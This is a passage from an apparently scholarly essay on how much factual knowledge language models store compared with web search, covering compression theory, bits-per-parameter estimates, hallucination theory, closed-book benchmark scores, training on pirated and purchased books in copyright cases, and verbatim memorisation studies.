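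The second of these results did not replicate when Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the colour-naming experiment with a larger sample, as part of a project to replicate 21 social science experiments. The result about saved files has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well if they had reason to trust the computer to save it. People may therefore rely on outside storage when it seems dependable, but a laboratory task with trivia can't show that years of searching leave them knowing less.

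Searching the web may also lead people to overestimate how much they know. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) had some participants search for answers to questions such as how a zip works. Those participants then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who hadn't searched did, even when the searches returned nothing useful. The experiments measured only these self-ratings, so they don't show that searching made people's explanations worse. However, people who overestimate what they know have less reason to check it and may stop searching too early.

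### How far the comparison extends to language models

Patent libraries mattered because most inventors had no other convenient way to read patents. They raised local patenting by nearly a fifth, but Furman and colleagues reported in their 2018 working paper that this boost disappeared after the internet arrived. The abstract of the published article does not repeat that finding. If the finding is right, the libraries stopped having a measurable effect even though their contents were the same. A language model reaches people who already have the web, so one that only stored public documents would probably add little.

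Wikipedia is a closer precedent. Its articles summarise published work, and researchers at wealthy institutions can usually read the originals. The new chemistry articles still influenced these researchers, which suggests that selecting and explaining published work helps even people who can read it themselves.

A newspaper strike separated the effect of selection from that of access more cleanly. While the *New York Times* was not printing, its science journalists kept writing up findings from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and doctors could still read the journal. Thompson and Hanley describe how Phillips and colleagues used the strike to distinguish the effect of publicity from journalists' talent for spotting important papers. Coverage in the *Times* increased a paper's first-year citations by 72.8%. This suggests that even experts overlook relevant work they could easily read.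 But citations measure attention, and neither this study nor the Wikipedia experiment shows how much anyone's research improved.

A language model can help more than a newspaper or an encyclopedia because it selects and explains information in response to a particular person's problem. Tang and Ng had to recognise which symptoms were distinctive and turn them into search terms. A patient can describe the same symptoms to a model in ordinary words, and the model may supply the medical terms and a list of possible causes. Broadband in Norway gave an advantage to people who could do abstract work, but a model may do some of that work for people who can't, so the Norwegian results are a weak guide to who will gain from models.

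The contrast between documents and explanations is also blurred, because libraries offered human help along with documents. Each patent library had to provide trained staff who helped visitors search, and Chen and colleagues allowed library users to ask a librarian. Some of what these studies attribute to access must therefore have come from that help. A fair comparison would set a model against a library's staff as well as its documents.

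The benefits of better access to information may take years to appear, because an inventor may read a patent long before finding a use for it, and people need practice with any new tool. Furman and colleagues followed inventors for five years after a library opened, and Berkes and Nencka followed towns for twenty. An experiment that gives people a model for an afternoon could miss these gains, but in a study lasting several years, researchers could mistake other changes for the model's effect.

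The historical studies provide the least evidence about stored knowledge itself. Furman and colleagues recount that Jack Kilby, co-inventor of the integrated circuit, regularly read patents in the hope that "someday maybe a millionth of it will be useful". He was storing facts before he had a question they could answer, which is much closer to training a model than to running a search. The libraries made such reading easier, but somebody still had to do it. None of these studies compares people who had already read widely with people who could only look things up, so none can measure the value of Kilby's habit.

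## Theory of how much a model's weights hold and lose

Developers train a language model on far more text than its weights can reproduce. Information theory offers a way to measure how much the weights keep, and experiments on small models have estimated this amount.

### Predicting text and compressing it

Software that predicts text well can store it in less space, by giving expected words short codes and surprising words long ones. If a model gives a token probability p, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long. (A bit is a single 0 or 1.) If a model gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 1/64 after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", storing the word takes 6 bits. At a probability of 0.9, it takes about 0.15 bits.

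No single code can be a fraction of a bit long, so the method encodes a whole passage at once. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe how this works:

1. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among all the possible next tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability.
2. Keep the share belonging to the token that actually comes next, and divide it in the same way for the token after that.
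3. At the end of the passage, write down in binary a number that lies inside the remaining interval.

"Language Modeling Is Compression" gives the example of encoding the letters "AIXI". The model divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters according to their probabilities, and A gets 0 to 0.45. That part is divided the same way for the second letter, and I narrows it to 0.09–0.36. Predictable text leaves a wide interval, which takes only a few digits to identify. Anyone with the same model can use those digits to repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

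The length of the code is almost exactly the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, which is the quantity that training lowers. A model with a lower loss on some text can therefore store that text in fewer bits (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024). Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, while the common program gzip compressed it to 32.3%. But the recipient needs a copy of Chinchilla to unpack the file. When Delétang and colleagues included the 140 gigabytes of weights, the compressed version was 140 times as large as the original, and a model this big saves space only on terabytes of text.

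This method loses nothing, because it keeps both the model and a code that corrects the model's predictions. Someone using a chatbot has the model without the corrections, so they can't recover anything recorded only in the corrections.

### Chiang's blurry JPEG

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared this loss to a photocopier's error. In 2013 a German company copied a floor plan, and the copy labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres. To save space, the photocopier had stored one copy of labels that looked alike and printed it three times, so the result was sharp and readable but wrong. Chiang argued that ChatGPT resembles a copy of the web compressed to about 1% of its size, with plausible text filling the gaps. He ended by asking how much use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original.

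His account of made-up answers has held up reasonably well, but his claim that users will "never get an exact match" was already wrong. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had found that models reproduce some training passages word for word. Unlike a JPEG, which blurs the whole picture, a model's weights may hold one page exactly and nothing of the next. Word-for-word reproduction is more common when the model is larger, when the training text contains more copies of the passage, and when the prompt quotes more of it.

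Chiang also wrote that the analogy would no longer apply if models began to produce text good enough to train new models. Developers now routinely train models on such text. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written answers. It identified 37.5% of medical codes in a multiple-choice test, compared with 22.1% for the same model before this training. By Chiang's test, this weakens the analogy, but perhaps less than it seems, because some of these methods train only on answers that a checker has marked correct, and the checker supplies information that the first model lacked.

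### Measuring bits per parameter

To measure how much a model's weights can hold, researchers need training text whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and chose each person's attributes at random from fixed lists of 67,200 birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2 bits), 100 subjects (6.6 bits) and 263 employers (8.0 bits). Each person also had a city of work, which added no information because the employer determined it. The facts about each person therefore came to about 47 bits, not counting the name.

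Allen-Zhu and Li turned facts about invented people into short biographies, trained models on them from scratch, and calculated the fewest bits each model must hold to predict the facts as accurately as it did. Well-trained models levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, the facts about one person take up about 23 parameters.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used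 for memorisation.

The two estimates differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted every bit by which a model could shorten its training strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is the better guide to usable knowledge. Both estimates come from ideal conditions. The models that memorised random strings had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000.

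The 2-bit figure also requires training to present each fact about 1,000 times, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 presentations. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models trained with 100 presentations of each useful fact stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 presentations, the same junk reduced stored useful knowledge only by a factor of 1.3. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page, cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

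### A trillion parameters and a training corpus

These figures allow a rough comparison between a large model and the text it learned from.

| Quantity | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The weights as a file | 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB |
| Facts the weights can hold | 2 bits per parameter | 0.25 TB |
| Anything the weights can hold | 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.45 TB |
| The training text | 15 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each | 45 TB |
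| The training text, compressed without loss | 8.3% of its original size | 3.7 TB |

Morris and colleagues report that a recent model with only 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a larger model may well see more. They put that text at about 7 terabytes, which is probably a slip because it allows less than half a byte per token. Three bytes per token is the top of the range that Delétang and colleagues mention. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, but messier web pages would probably compress less.

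On these assumptions, the weights can hold between 1/180 and 1/100 of the training text, which is close to Chiang's 1%. Even if the text is compressed first, they can hold only between 1/15 and 1/8 of it, so most of the text must be lost.

However, most of a typical text doesn't convey facts. The sample biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper has about 330 characters, or 2,640 bits, but conveys only 47 bits of facts. The rest is wording that a reader could guess or wouldn't miss. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each, could hold about 140 times that. Nobody has counted the knowledge in every textbook, so the estimate could be far off, but it would have to be more than 100 times too low before such a model ran out of room. Lack of space is therefore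 probably not why a model fails to recall something in Wikipedia.

### Rare facts go first

A more likely reason is that the fact appeared too rarely in training. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted, for each of a set of trivia questions, the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that named both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

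Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare questions simply because those questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, whereas the models did worst on them. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents were responsible. However, the document counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

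Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more training text would help much, because facts that were rare in one of the five collections they compared tended to be rare in the others, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. They estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) parameters to do well on rare facts from memory. The estimate extrapolates from one family of 2022 models, and training methods have changed a good deal since.

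### Why the errors sound confident

A model that has lost a fact, or was never trained on it, can give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model that generates statements must make errors at a rate of at least

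error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging validity) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies at one particular threshold. Ordinary training keeps δ small. For birthdays that never appeared in training, telling the right date from a wrong one is guesswork, so the misjudging rate is close to 1/2. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny. The bound then comes close to 1, meaning that nearly every such birthday the model produces is wrong.

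Kalai and colleagues use an old statistical result to estimate how many facts are missing. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next mention would be of somebody new is then roughly 200/1,000. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model with no further training should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

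Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of their bound is uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and adds new bounds. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the exact relationship changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The 20% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict a particular model's error rate.

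The theory also differs from Chiang's explanation that errors come from information lost in compression. Kalai and colleagues' bound would hold even for a model with unlimited storage, because it concerns facts that the training text never supplied.

Developers train models further before release, and could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues attribute slow progress on this to the way most tests are scored. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer scored minus one, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would improve the expected score only above 50% confidence.

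### Closed-book scores in 2026

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,311 factual questions without search. The questions fall into seven levels of obscurity, from ones that a tiny model can answer to ones about the research topics of computer scientists with a few dozen citations. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the seven levels.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at level 6 |
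|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 83.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 75.8% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning (Anthropic) | 75.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 67.6% | 20.3% |

At level 7 the best models scored 22–28%, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses. The average gives easy and obscure questions equal weight, but the world contains far more obscure facts than easy ones, so a score of 83% doesn't mean that a model knows 83% of facts.

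The scores also don't measure how often a model was confidently wrong, because Li gives both wrong answers and refusals zero. Kalai and colleagues criticise this marking scheme, and it distorts the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 61.9%, below versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Li thinks the most likely reason is that the later Opus models decline to answer more often. A refusal may be much more useful than a wrong answer to a user who can search.

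Among the 93 open models whose size Li knew, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. At constant size, scores rose by 1.6 points a year, which could be chance. Other researchers have claimed that what a model of a given size can do on standard benchmarks doubles every three and a half months. If that applied to facts, Li's scores would have risen by about 15 points a year. One would expect little or no rise if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits.

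Part of this neat pattern comes from how Li built the test. He sorted questions into levels by which of six models, from small to large, could answer them, and dropped about 15% of candidates because a smaller model answered them correctly but a larger one didn't. Even so, judging by the scores, Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of a quadrillion parameters seems too high for moderately obscure facts, though the two sets of questions are too different for a direct comparison.

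### Answers that no document contains

Chiang himself saw a problem with comparing a model to a blurry copy, which can only return a worse version of what went in. The best way to compress a million worked sums, he noted, is to write a calculator, which can then do sums that were never in the file. He thought GPT-3 had fallen well short of that. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only 10% of five-digit problems right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. But he pointed out that most of its correct answers appear nowhere on the web, so even in 2023 the model was doing something other than recalling pages, though not very well.

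When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised small collections more or less whole. Once a collection exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common. Chinchilla, a language model, learned from text, yet it compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, better than the image format PNG. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to pick up patterns in whatever input it is given, an ability that no stored page could provide.

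Although compression is still a good description of training, "blurry copy" is a poor description of the resulting model, because enough compression forces a model to learn rules that it can use to produce answers nobody wrote down.

### Using stored facts together

Facts in the weights are less flexible than facts in a person's notes. Berglund and colleagues (2024) call it the "reversal curse" when a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A. The way models learn helps explain this. Training on the invented sentence "Zenna Marsh founded the Corley Institute" makes the institute more probable after the founder's name, but does little to make her name more probable after a question about the institute. A search engine would find the page containing that sentence from either name.

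Chaining facts is also unreliable. If a model recalls each of two facts 70% of the time, and the failures are independent, it recalls both only 49% of the time. It also has to recall the first fact before it can look for the second. Writing out the intermediate step helps, because the model can then read it like any other text.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, do this without prompting. Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, each an ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart. On the multiple-choice test of medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and its reasoning counterpart R1 scored 77.8%. When the researchers told both models to work down the classification from chapter to section to code, V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 only to 79.2%. V3's weights therefore already held the information needed for many of the questions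 it had first missed.

Developers' training methods differ in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They found facts that appear often in public training text but that a small model got wrong in all three attempts. They then trained the model on unrelated facts by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Afterwards, the model recalled 10.1% of the facts it had previously missed but still missed the rest. Ordinary training on the same material recovered about 1%.

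R1's advantage over V3 grows with the length of the chain. Zhang and colleagues gave both models pairs of patent codes and asked for the nearest category containing both codes. V3 traced two-link paths better, scoring 0.865 out of 1 to R1's 0.725, but R1 was ahead from four links onwards and led by 0.107 at six. The exact figures are imprecise because there were only 20 questions at each length.

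Li's results suggest that reasoning can help a model reach a stored fact indirectly but can't recover one that training never stored. Across 30 pairs, turning on reasoning raised closed-book accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, with no benefit on the most obscure questions. A model can work through the hierarchy of medical or patent codes, but the year someone founded a small museum has no such structure.

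### What theory can and cannot settle

The arithmetic shows that a model can't remember the whole web, and the work on frequency shows that its weights hold most securely the facts that appear on thousands of pages. This gives sceptics a better argument than Chiang's. Anyone with a search engine can find those common facts in seconds, and the weights have often lost the facts that take an afternoon to find. If people needed only single facts, and knew which ones they needed, stored knowledge would mostly save them time.

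Don Swanson's discovery that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome shows why that argument is incomplete. Both halves of the discovery were already published, and neither was necessarily a long-tail fact. Only the connection between them was missing. A trillion-parameter model has room for both literatures, but that doesn't determine whether it will connect them. Zhang and colleagues tested chains within a single classification, where the links are known in advance and the question names both ends of the chain. That is much easier than noticing a link nobody has asked about.

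The number of bits a model stores is also a poor measure of the value of its knowledge. A stranger's birthday and the safe dose of a drug may take up the same space. The value of the weights depends on which facts they hold, which depends on what the developer trained them on, and on whether retrieval can supply the rest. Assessing these factors requires records and experiments.

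## Records of what models were trained on beyond the searchable web

Developers have trained models on a great deal of text that a search engine would not show, so some facts in the weights may come from text a searcher could not have read. Much of the evidence comes from copyright lawsuits, in which AI companies have had to explain where they got their books.

A searcher may fail to reach a text for any of four reasons:

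1. The text isn't online at all, like many older print books. Anyone who knows which book they want can still buy or borrow it.
2. It is online behind a paywall. A search engine often shows the title and a summary, and people with a subscription or a university login can read the rest.
3. It is free to read, but search engines haven't indexed it, or they rank it so low that nobody scrolls down to it.
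4. Somebody has deleted it. A web archive may hold a copy, though finding one usually requires the old address.

The evidence that models have trained on such text is much better for the first two cases than for the last two.

### Books that Anthropic downloaded and bought

The most detailed account comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued Anthropic. In its *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the company set out to collect "all the books in the world".

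| Source | When | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, a collection of pirated books | Early 2021 | 196,640 |
| Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | June 2021 | At least 5 million |
| Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate library | July 2022 | At least 2 million |
| Print books, bought and scanned | From 2024 | Millions |

Many of the print books were second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The judge ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

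The seven million pirated copies represent far fewer than seven million titles. One of the nine books in the case, Andrea Bartz's *The Herd*, appeared five times in the pirate collections. The same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives a better count. It approved a settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The list of works covers only the two larger pirate libraries and leaves out books whose owners hadn't registered them promptly with the US Copyright Office. The number of different titles is therefore between about half a million and seven million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed, so the settlement may not be final.

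Anthropic's having a copy of a book also doesn't show that it trained a model on it. A work qualified for the settlement if Anthropic had downloaded it, whether or not any model trained on it. The fair-use order describes engineers choosing subsets of the library for each model and testing whether more, fewer or different books gave better results. For example, Anthropic trained two models on different selections of scanned books, each a fraction of the total. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into various models, then took it back, and the two sides were still disputing it when the judge ruled. The order therefore establishes that Anthropic trained on books from all these sources, but not which books went into which version of Claude.

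Anthropic chose books more for the quality of their writing than to fill gaps in what the web covers. The judge wrote that it valued their creative expression, and above all "good writing" that "an editor would approve of". He added that the company could have managed without any books if it had spent more on writers, engineers and energy. A model trained on a well-written history will still learn some history, but a developer who wanted to teach facts that search engines miss would choose a different collection.

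The print purchases are weaker evidence of offline knowledge than they first appear. All nine of the authors' books were among the scans, but six were also in the pirate collections, so digital copies of those six were already circulating. Some of the millions of second-hand books must exist only on paper, but the order doesn't give a number.

### Meta's sources, and what a licence buys

Thirteen authors brought a similar suit against Meta, which develops the Llama models. Another judge of the same court decided it two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away, so most of the data had been on the open web. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub, a collection of out-of-copyright books, and Books3.

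Meta had already released both models when LeCun told senators that language models train on "publicly available data". That description was accurate only if it included pirated books posted online, such as those in Books3.

Meta wanted books for much the same reason as Anthropic. One of its expert witnesses called them "long but consistent", which makes them useful for teaching a model to keep track of a long text. Meta first tried to license them. Publishers Weekly reports that negotiations stalled in spring 2023, that Mark Zuckerberg then approved the use of unlicensed material, and that Meta obtained at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books. The Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers, says the unlicensed material came to hundreds of terabytes and included articles as well as books. If scientific articles were a large part of it, they would matter more here than the novels,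 because journals keep so much specialist knowledge behind paywalls.

Licensing deals are less direct evidence of what models hold. According to *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025), Reddit granted OpenAI and Google access to its posts for a reported $60 million a year. The deals gave the companies permission and convenient bulk access to text that anyone can already read and find through search engines. A deal with a publisher of textbooks or journals would be better evidence of training on text beyond the searchable web. Anthropic wrote to major publishers in spring 2024 and let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company, unnamed in the fair-use order, reached an agreement with one of them.

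Jia and Nagaraj note that most commercial developers, including many who release a model's weights, don't disclose their training data. Researchers who want to know whether a model was trained on closed text have therefore had to infer it from the model's behaviour.

### Recognising paywalled books

O'Reilly Media sells books on programming and technology and lets anyone read samples of them. Researchers, including the company's founder, used this mix of paid and free text to test whether OpenAI's models had trained on the books. They showed a model a passage from a book alongside paraphrases of it and asked which was the original. A model that has trained on the book should choose correctly more often than one that hasn't.

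The researchers compared books published before a model's training ended with books published afterwards, which it can't have seen. Their score is the probability that an earlier book gets a higher recognition rate than a later one, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64% on the free samples and 54% on the paywalled text, while the newer GPT-4o recognised the paywalled text better. This suggests that OpenAI began training on paywalled books between the two models. One possible source is LibGen, which held every book in the test.

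Several things could distort the results of such a test. Newer models may be better at telling human writing from a machine's paraphrase, whether or not they have seen the book. Comparing earlier books with later ones should correct for this if the two groups are otherwise alike. Readers also quote paywalled books on public websites, so a model may know a passage without having trained on the book itself.

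GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model whose training data ended at the same time, showed no sign of having been trained on the paywalled text. OpenAI may have trained it on different data, or on the same books without the small model retaining them. If the second explanation is right, the test can miss text that a developer used, but the omission makes no practical difference to someone asking what a model can contribute.

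### Remembering details from a book

Jia and Nagaraj tested whether models knew details of what books say, which requires more than picking out an original passage. They took passages from 12,916 books, hid a character's name in each passage, and asked models to supply it. In one passage from the children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, the hidden name was "Grover". Books3 contained 6,349 of the books.

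Comparing books in Books3 directly with books outside it would be unfair, because the books people pirate may also be the ones people discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj instead compared accuracy across publication years. The pirate library behind Books3 had been especially active in some years, so a book's chance of inclusion depended heavily on when it was published. They attributed the differences in accuracy to Books3.

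Inclusion raised accuracy by an estimated 21–23% for OpenAI's models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model, but had no detectable effect on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The effect was larger for less popular books, which makes sense because a model can learn a bestseller's characters from reviews and summaries, while an obscure novel may be the only place where its characters appear.

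In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag calls the result an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The method does assume that people write as much online about books from one year as from another, which is hard to check. If they don't, the comparison will attribute to Books3 knowledge that came from elsewhere. Jia and Nagaraj accept that filling in names is a narrow test and that their link between pirated data and performance is indirect.

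Sag's second objection counts against any claim that pirated books made the models much more useful, but it matters less here. A search engine often can't supply details such as a minor character's name in a little-read novel, because the full text isn't on an open page. The experiment suggests that large models retain some of these details and learned at least some of them from the books themselves.

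### Reproducing whole books

Measuring how much text a model can reproduce word for word gives a lower limit on how much of its training text it kept. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They chose half of the books at random and the other half deliberately, to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the writers suing Meta. To show how much the results vary, the table covers two novels and three models that trained on Books3. It gives the share of each book that lies in short passages the model would reproduce exactly at least half the time.

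| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 43.26% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 (65 billion) | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.08% | 0.26% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The judge found that Llama could not reproduce enough of the plaintiffs' text to matter, and the figures for *Sandman Slim* are consistent with that finding. A looser count includes any passage the model would reproduce at least once in a thousand attempts. By that count, Llama 3.1 holds nearly all of *Harry Potter* and Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. That is still as much text as roughly 1,200 books, though much of it probably comes from a few famous ones.

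Cooper and colleagues checked that the models weren't producing the right words by chance. They ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. The models reproduced nothing from these except copyright notices and well-known quotations.

*Memorization* (2025) also reports that Llama models retain more of popular books, which are more likely to appear many times in the training text, and that Llama 3 could produce a close copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* in the models it tested. It also found that exact matching misses passages a model remembers with a word or two changed, so the earlier figures are somewhat too low.

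Commercial models can hold whole books too. The judge in *Bartz* assumed for the sake of argument that Claude's underlying models had memorised the authors' works, but noted that software filtered what reached the public and that nobody alleged Claude had given users a copy. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced *Harry Potter* and *1984* almost in full. These were exceptions, and more often a model's output matched part of the first chapter and then diverged from the text.

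The books that models can recite are among the least useful for someone with a search engine. Libraries stock them, and hundreds of websites explain their plots. A technical manual that only a few thousand people have read would be more useful, but a model is much less likely to be able to recite it, because memorisation depends on how often a text is repeated in the training data.

A model that can't recite a book may still have learned from it, just as a student can remember how a disease spreads without remembering a sentence of the textbook. Developers also train models not to recite. The US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, records that Meta did this with Llama, so a low score may partly reflect that training. Tests of wording and tests of names set only loose bounds on how much a model learned from a book. Measuring how much it learned from a closed textbook's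 content would require questions whose answers appear in the textbook and nowhere on the open web.

### What people can already reach

Sceptics can reply that none of this text was secret. Developers downloaded pirated books from shadow libraries, which offer them free to anyone willing to break copyright law, and bought the print books from ordinary distributors and retailers. A reader with a library card or a university login can lawfully read much of the same material. Amodei's 2023 claim also covered knowledge that isn't in textbooks, and records of companies collecting books can't support that part.

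The reply works best for people who already know which book they need. A catalogue lists titles, authors and subjects, but it rarely shows that chapter nine of a book on shipbuilding contains a useful remark about corrosion. Services that search inside books help only if the reader guesses the words the author used. Anthropic's staff had this problem with their own collection. According to the fair-use order, the company examined how its researchers looked for a book, then improved its catalogue and built search tools.

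A developer could also benefit from closed text by letting its model search a private library of scanned books like that one, so that the model wouldn't need to remember them. The order doesn't describe Anthropic offering this to Claude's users, but the judge did accept that a company may keep searchable scans of books it has bought. Some of the advantage of closed text could therefore come from retrieval rather than from the weights.

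The case for models as a source for free pages that search engines rank low, or for pages that have vanished, rests mostly on how developers collect text. Common Crawl copies pages regardless of how Google would rank them, and its copies survive when the originals disappear. Models trained on Books3 can still reproduce parts of it, although its full text is no longer publicly available. But model weights tend to lose text from an obscure page that appeared only once. Anyone can also download Common Crawl, though few people searching for an answer would think of it or have the equipment to search it.

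The remaining difference is mainly one of scale. A person reading a book a day would need about 1,300 years to finish the works on the settlement list. No one can read that much to prepare for an unexpected question, and a search engine can't summarise books it hasn't indexed. A model can answer from any of these books that had a lasting effect on its weights, and the user doesn't have to guess which one to open.

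Stored knowledge probably adds the most to search for facts that appear in many closed books but not on free pages, such as the working knowledge of a specialised trade. A model is less likely to retain a fact from a single closed book, and facts on many free pages are easy to look up. A fact repeated across closed books gives the model several chances to learn it, while paywalls would keep a searcher from finding it. Counting such facts would require knowing which books a model was trained on, and the spreadsheet that Anthropic took back is the kind of record that would show this.

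## Test sets that compare models with people who have the web

Even without records of the training text, researchers can test whether models correctly answer questions that people with a search engine get wrong. Several groups have written test sets of such questions. They usually compare a model using only its weights with a person who has the whole web. If the model scores higher, it has more than made up for having no search, but the score doesn't show whether it remembered more or reasoned better.

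### GPQA

Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web freely. The questions are called "Google-proof" only because the outsiders mostly failed to answer them correctly.

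*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises results in which people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes identified in hindsight. People from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes on average and scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Allowing for guesses makes the outsiders' result look worse. Suppose a person works out or finds the answer to a fraction k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

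score = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 34% gives k = 12%, and 65% gives k = 53%. On this assumption, a capable outsider with half an hour of web access reached the answer to about one question in eight. The assumption is crude, because people who can rule out an option or two guess better than chance, and people who fall for a wrong option do worse.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. The 2025 scores in the table come from *VeRA* (2026), a study of rewritten test questions. The 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, except the last, which OpenAI reported in September.

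| Model | Year | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 92.8% |
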